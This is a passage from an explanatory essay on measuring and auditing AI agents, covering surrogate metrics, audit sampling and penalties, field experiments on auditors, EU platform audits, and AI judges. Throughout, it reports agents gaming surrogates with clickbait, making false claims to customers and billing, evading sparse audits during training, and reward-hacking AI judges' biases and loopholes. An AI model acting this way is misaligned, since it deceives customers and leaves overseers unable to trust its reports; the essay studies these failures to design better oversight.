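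When some of a test's long-run outcomes are already known, Chen recommends a method called PPI++. It starts from the effect measured among customers who joined early enough for their outcomes to be known, and uses predictions for all customers to make that estimate more precise. Bad predictions then reduce the precision but don't bias the result, provided that enough of the early customers have bought something and that they resemble the later ones. The method can't help a company that must decide before any outcomes are known.

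### Business metrics and benefit to users

At Netflix, a company metric at two weeks agreed with the same metric at two months, but this can't show whether viewers were better off. YouTube's watch time rose after the company demoted trashy videos. That was good for YouTube, but people can also watch more of something they later regret. A longer experiment solves the problem of delay, but it doesn't make watch time a measure of benefit to viewers.

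Asking users directly is also hard, largely because small effects take large samples to detect. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes can alter how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but seldom move satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A test that finds no change in well-being is therefore weak evidence that the ranking change was harmless, especially if the effect would take months to build up.

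Experiments also overrepresent a product's heaviest users. A two-week test leaves out anyone who doesn't open the app during that time, including people who left because of earlier changes.

### When an agent trains on the surrogate

The figures on reversals describe changes that people devised and tested. An agent trained on a surrogate searches for the change that scores highest, which could be one of the rare ones that reverse. Suppose an agent can make 1,000 changes to a feed. Of these, 990 raise two-week activity by at most 0.3 percent and cause no later harm. The other 10 use clickbait, which raises activity by 0.4 percent for two weeks but lowers it over two years. Only 1 percent of the changes reverse, but an agent that picks the highest two-week score will always choose one of them.

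One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how a surrogate can fail in this way. In past experiments, engagement on day 7 may have predicted engagement on day 60, because people who came back after a week had found something they liked. A team that wants a better day-7 figure can send everybody a notification every seven days. People then come back because of the notification, and day-7 engagement no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before. An agent could learn to do the same from its reward, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because goodbyes attracted hearts.

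There is little direct evidence on training with a surrogate index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to learn which subscribers should get a discount. Sigerson and colleagues note that the resulting policy did about as well as one trained on real long-term outcomes, but that the test comparing them had little power to detect a difference. An agent that only hands out discounts also has fewer ways to exploit an index than one that writes its own messages.

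Spotify uses early signals but keeps the long-run outcome as the reward. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends new podcasts and aims for high engagement over 60 days. Each day, a statistical model uses the listening so far to update its estimate of a show's 60-day result and the uncertainty of that estimate. The system mostly recommends shows with high estimates, but it still tries uncertain ones that might turn out better. A show with a catchy title may get a high estimate on the first day, but the estimate will fall over the next few weeks if listeners don't return. In a randomized test, the system did better than one without these early signals, and Spotify now uses the method in production.

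Corrections arrive within 60 days at Spotify but would take a year for an agent rewarded for yearly renewals. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate. As with predictions of an ad's effect, the experiment has to include the agent trained on the surrogate. A company that left some users out of the seven-day notifications could compare the two groups after two months to see whether the impressive day-7 figures had led to a lasting benefit.

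## Audits of records and conduct

A holdout would credit the sales agent with the dental clinics' purchase, even though the agent won it with a false promise. Detecting the false promise requires an audit, which checks individual records against independent evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|
| The agent told the clinics the truth about the software | The messages and the product's documentation |
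| The shop refunded the customer for her coat | The bank's payment record |
| A conversation counts as resolved under the contract | The transcript and the contract |
| Reported ad revenue leaves out shipping and tax | The orders and the formula |
| The clinics would not have subscribed without the agent | None |

An auditor who certifies 810 renewals confirms only that 810 customers renewed. A holdout might still show that the agent caused ten of them.

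Audits also depend on who keeps the records. If a vendor's log leaves out the conversations that went badly, an auditor who samples the log will never see them. The company can avoid this problem by starting from records the vendor doesn't control, such as those of its own payments and phone calls, and tracing them back to the agent.

### How many cases to check

Suppose an auditor checks $n$ randomly chosen decisions and finds that a share $p$ of them are bad. At 95 percent confidence, the margin of error is

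$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is one half. Setting it to two percentage points in that worst case gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}401.$$

The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. A small correction for finite populations lowers the sample size to 2,345 if the agent made 100,000 decisions and leaves it at 2,401 if the agent made a billion. At ten minutes per case, the audit takes about 400 hours either way. If only 5 percent of the decisions are bad, the same sample measures that rate to within one percentage point.

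This works only if every decision has a known chance of selection and the agent can't tell which ones the auditor will pick. The sample gives just one overall figure, so a company that wants equally precise figures for each of 50 countries needs 50 samples, or about 120,000 cases.

The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare failures. If an agent gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 2,400 has a 79 percent chance of containing no such case, yet a billion conversations would contain about 100,000 of them. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb, an auditor who finds no failures in $n$ conversations can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below $3/n$. For 2,400 conversations that limit is 0.125 percent, which still allows up to 1.25 million failures in a billion. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once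 in 10,000 conversations, the auditor would need to check about 30,000.

Auditors can review far fewer conversations if they sample more heavily where failures are likely. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, and all of those conversations are among the 1 percent that mention medication. The rate in that group is one in 100, so a random sample of 300 from it has a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. But the auditor has to guess correctly where the failures are. An agent that loses reward for bad advice about medication may also give it in conversations where the customer never uses the word "medication".

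### What a false claim has to cost

An audit of 1 percent of cases leaves 99 percent of false claims undiscovered, so it has to discourage them in some other way. Let $g$ be what a vendor gains from a false claim and $q$ the probability of an audit. If the auditor catches the claim, the vendor forfeits the gain and pays a penalty $P$. The false claim loses money on average when

$$(1-q)\,g - qP < 0, \quad\text{or}\quad P > g\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

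At an audit rate of 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 9 times the gain. At 1 percent, it has to exceed 99 times the gain, which is $198 for a support conversation falsely billed at $2. The vendor that charged 5 percent of the clinics' $12,000 subscription gained $600, so at the same audit rate the penalty would have to exceed $59,400. If auditors recognize only half of the false claims they examine, the effective audit rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the multiple rises from 99 to 199.

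A company can write this penalty into a contract without calling it a fine. If 8 percent of the audited resolutions are false, the company deducts 8 percent from the whole bill. At an audit rate of 1 percent, each false claim in the sample then costs the vendor 100 times its price, which is the payment for that claim plus 99 times the same amount. False claims therefore earn nothing on average, and any further penalty makes them lose money.

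Mistaken verdicts limit how large penalties can be. If auditors wrongly reject 5 percent of honest claims, an honest vendor loses 5 percent of its revenue under this rule, whatever the audit rate. A small vendor may also be unable to pay, and raising the penalty beyond everything it owns adds no deterrence.

### Penalties for a trained model

A fine can change what a vendor does, but it doesn't by itself change how an already trained agent behaves. The penalty affects the agent only if it is included in the training reward, and including it makes the arithmetic above less reliable.

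One problem with rare audits is that they make the training signal noisy. If a training batch contains 100 false claims and each has a 1 percent chance of an audit, there is a 37 percent chance that the auditor checks none of them. Training on that batch then reinforces making false claims. Over many batches, the rare penalties should offset this, but only if the training method preserves their size.

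GRPO, the training method that distorted forecasts, weakens the deterrent effect of a large penalty because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight answers to the same question. Four are honest and earn nothing, and four are false and earn $g$ unless an auditor catches them. In 96 percent of such groups no audit happens, so the false answers score +1 and the honest ones −1. When an auditor does catch a false answer, the penalty also increases the standard deviation, so the answer scores about −2.6 at worst. Training therefore still favours false claims, and raising the penalty from 99 times the gain to 9,900 times changes almost nothing.

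It is better to use fewer training examples and audit all of them. Checking all of 2,000 conversations takes as much work as checking 1 percent of 200,000, and when every conversation is checked ($q = 1$), the penalty only has to take away the agent's gain. The penalty also has to apply to every false claim, not once per kind of misconduct as in the Old Bailey experiments.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

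Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of what happens when they don't. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

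The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. They chose an auditor at random for each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

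Engineers who rechecked factories under the old system found that 29 percent of audit readings falsely reported compliance with the pollution limit. Auditors reported about 37 percent of readings just below the limit, but the engineers found only about 10 percent there. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their client.

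The factories' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters cut theirs. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest sanctions, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. They also warn that the engineers who did the rechecks might start colluding with auditors if the reforms ran longer.

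### Road projects in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, varied the chance of an audit across 608 Javanese villages that were about to build roads with government money. Normally, about 4 percent of such projects got a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages to hear, before construction began, that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

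To measure theft, a separate team of engineers dug up samples of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared that with the villages' accounts. In villages that had not been promised an audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that had. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a similar difference that includes culverts and retaining walls is significant.

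Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as badly kept ledgers and missing receipts, and rarely proved theft. The effective detection rate was therefore far below 100 percent, and prosecutions were rare. The audits seemed to work best where the village head would soon face re-election and so had more to lose.

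Officials also seem to have switched to a benefit the auditors didn't examine. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Olken acknowledges that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, though other evidence in the study makes favouritism more likely.

Villagers' complaints were a weaker check. Anonymous comment forms reduced the missing money only where schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, the comments were more favourable and theft didn't fall. A vendor that decides which customers receive its satisfaction survey has a similar opportunity to skew the responses.

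The lesson about who chooses and pays the auditor probably carries over to AI vendors, which also want to keep their clients and their income, but the measured effects may not. In the experiments, a second team could visit the same chimney or dig up the same road, whereas a support conversation may leave only the vendor's transcript. Both experiments also used far more checking than is practical for millions of decisions. Olken cites evidence from call centres that extra monitoring has diminishing returns, so a moderate audit rate might achieve most of the benefit, but neither experiment tested one. The Indonesian officials also had to think of hiring their relatives, whereas an agent trained against an audit checklist can find gaps in the checklist by trial and error.

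### Ads shown to bots

Advertisers pay verification companies to keep their ads away from bots. In 2025 Adalytics, which analyses ad placements for large advertisers, reported that log files and invoices suggested that brands had paid for ads shown to bots that ran in known data centres and identified themselves as bots when they loaded a page. Some of these bots were on a standard industry list of bots.

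The report covered ads from 2019 to 2025 and criticized the three leading verification companies, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Human Security. According to PPC Land, their systems sometimes recognized a visitor as a bot, but the ad still appeared. AdExchanger reported that DoubleVerify and IAS each published a reply disputing the findings.

Part of the dispute is over whether advertisers paid for ads shown to bots. A company can block a bot before an ad appears or remove the ad from the bill afterwards, so an advertiser may not have paid for an ad that a bot received. AdExchanger found it unclear whether the affected advertisers had paid, but buyers pointed out that they pay the verification firms' fees in either case. An audit can answer the billing question by taking a random sample of ads shown to declared bots and checking whether each one appears on the final invoice,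 after any refunds.

In the US advertising industry, the Media Rating Council accredits measurement services after outside accountants audit their methods. Accreditation is evidence that a service follows the council's standards, but it doesn't establish that a particular advertiser's bill is correct.

Bots also corrupt the data that bidding agents learn from. In tests that PPC Land described in 2026, DoubleVerify found that AI bots made 15 percent of the clicks in campaigns without protection. DoubleVerify sells that protection and did the counting itself. If the figure is roughly right, an agent rewarded for clicks in such a campaign could raise its score by showing ads to more bots.

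### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo a yearly independent audit at their own expense, according to Google's (2025) report on its own audit. They must also give researchers access to data. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that fines for violations can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services subject to these requirements in August 2026, as a search engine.

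Each platform hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some platforms also defined the benchmarks for their own compliance. Albert (2025) read all 19 first-round reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks to society. Such a check can confirm that the documentation exists without showing whether a platform's feed harms anyone.

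X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's ongoing investigation, and hired BDO for the next round. BDO followed the guidance of an industry group and gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. Albert suspects that X chose an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The documents don't prove this, but X couldn't have chosen its auditor if auditors had been assigned at random.

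Auditors sometimes find against the platforms that pay them. KPMG, which conducts some of these audits itself, compared 23 audits from the second round in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and reported that duties about content moderation drew the most negative opinions. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* how, in the newest round, FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for not verifying users' ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. They caution that the reports don't establish whether platforms are keeping people safe. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear how many such videos it had missed.

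*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Auditors used inconsistent methods for the same legal duties and seldom tested the algorithms in depth. Their techniques, such as interviewing managers and inspecting documents, come from financial auditing and suit systems that stay the same between audits. A platform's own explanations can also be wrong. In an earlier study that the paper cites, TikTok told accounts that it was showing them 34 percent of their videos because they had "commented on similar videos", but these accounts had never commented on anything.

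Solarova and colleagues propose creating simulated users, having them behave in set ways, and recording what the platform shows them. To find out whether a platform targets ads at minors, an auditor could give simulated teenagers different interests and see whether their ads differ. This is an experiment on the algorithm, so auditors can learn what the feed would have shown someone else. But they can't measure the feed's effects on people, such as loneliness or worse sleep, because the users are simulated.

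Researchers with access to platform data could study such effects in real users, but that access is still incomplete. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Bruns's conference notes from September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), summarize one researcher's view that the access rules are helpful but imperfect. Even with full access, researchers who only observe users face the same problem as advertisers without a holdout.

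### AI judges as auditors

A language model can read every transcript for far less than a human reviewer would cost, so many companies use an AI judge, a model that reads what an agent did and gives a verdict. These companies no longer need to sample transcripts, but judging more of them does not make the verdicts more accurate.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automatic judge with thorough human review. Their small company runs an ordering agent for food and drink brands, and they tested the judge on simulated conversations with a Singapore coffee chain's agent. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems and the judge caught two. In another, reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the judge passed all 100.

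The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted suspected bugs in 125. But it could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under tone of voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. The result is therefore partly due to how the judge was connected to the pass/fail decision, and a better connection would have improved it. The sample is also small, and the company was studying its own system.

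Judges can also mistake a description of an action for the action. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, used a second model to review suspicious passing scores and found 143 that the evidence didn't support. In many of these cases, the first judge had mistaken plausible text for completed work. A judge that reviews refund conversations should therefore have the payment records as well as the transcripts.

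Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal systematic bias. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which judges agreed with themselves more than 95 percent of the time but were still biased.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 20 percent of false claims. They both miss 4 percent of them if their errors are independent, but 12 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as part of their reliability. According to research cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a different model can find errors that a reviewer based on the agent's own model misses, though the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

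Models can share a blind spot that experts don't have. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), human experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI systems, but an AI judge based on Qwen reversed the order. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, it gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490 points for overall usefulness and the human reviews 310. The researchers suspect that the judge mistook fluent, model-like prose for quality. It did better at checking whether a review covered the expected papers, which is closer to checking a record.

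### Correcting a judge's errors

If a company knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the totals. Let $a$ be the share of cases the judge flags, $s$ the share of bad cases it catches and $f$ the share of good cases it flags by mistake. The true share of bad cases is then

$$\frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

If a judge catches 60 percent of bad cases, wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones and flags 6 percent of all cases, the estimated true rate of bad cases is 6.9 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate correction from the same two error rates. No correction would work for the coffee chain's check, because it never flags anything and so gives the same result for a good agent and a bad one.

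*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the judge's error rates can depend on the behaviour it evaluates, so a company can't in general apply rates measured on one agent to a new one. Suppose the vendor updates its agent and the new version makes subtler false claims, of which the judge catches only 20 percent. If the judge still flags 6 percent of cases, the true rate of false claims is now 22 percent, but a company that uses the old error rates will still report 6.9 percent. The paper recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities.

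### Agents trained against a judge

Training can create exactly this kind of change. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of an answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random error. If an agent can raise $B$ more easily than $r_{\text{true}}$, training will teach it to flatter the judge's biases.

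Even in mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, models trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit judges that have no special training in grading, according to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026). In medicine and science, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared the judge used in training with a stronger one and found that models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Randomly leaving out 30 to 50 percent of the grading criteria at each step made the judge harder to exploit and lowered the training score only slightly.

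A loophole can also stay hidden until an agent tries it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a test with a judge that accepted any mathematical answer written outside the required box. One model began to exploit this after the judge accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which the researchers hadn't primed to give such answers, produced only 5 in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole. A judge that has worked well with one agent may therefore fail with another that starts with different habits.

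For this reason a company should keep some human verdicts out of training and use them only to test the judge. The sample of 2,400 cases can be used both to audit the agent and to test the judge, but it measures the judge less precisely. If 5 percent of the cases are bad, the sample contains only about 120 bad cases, and the estimated share that the judge misses has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.
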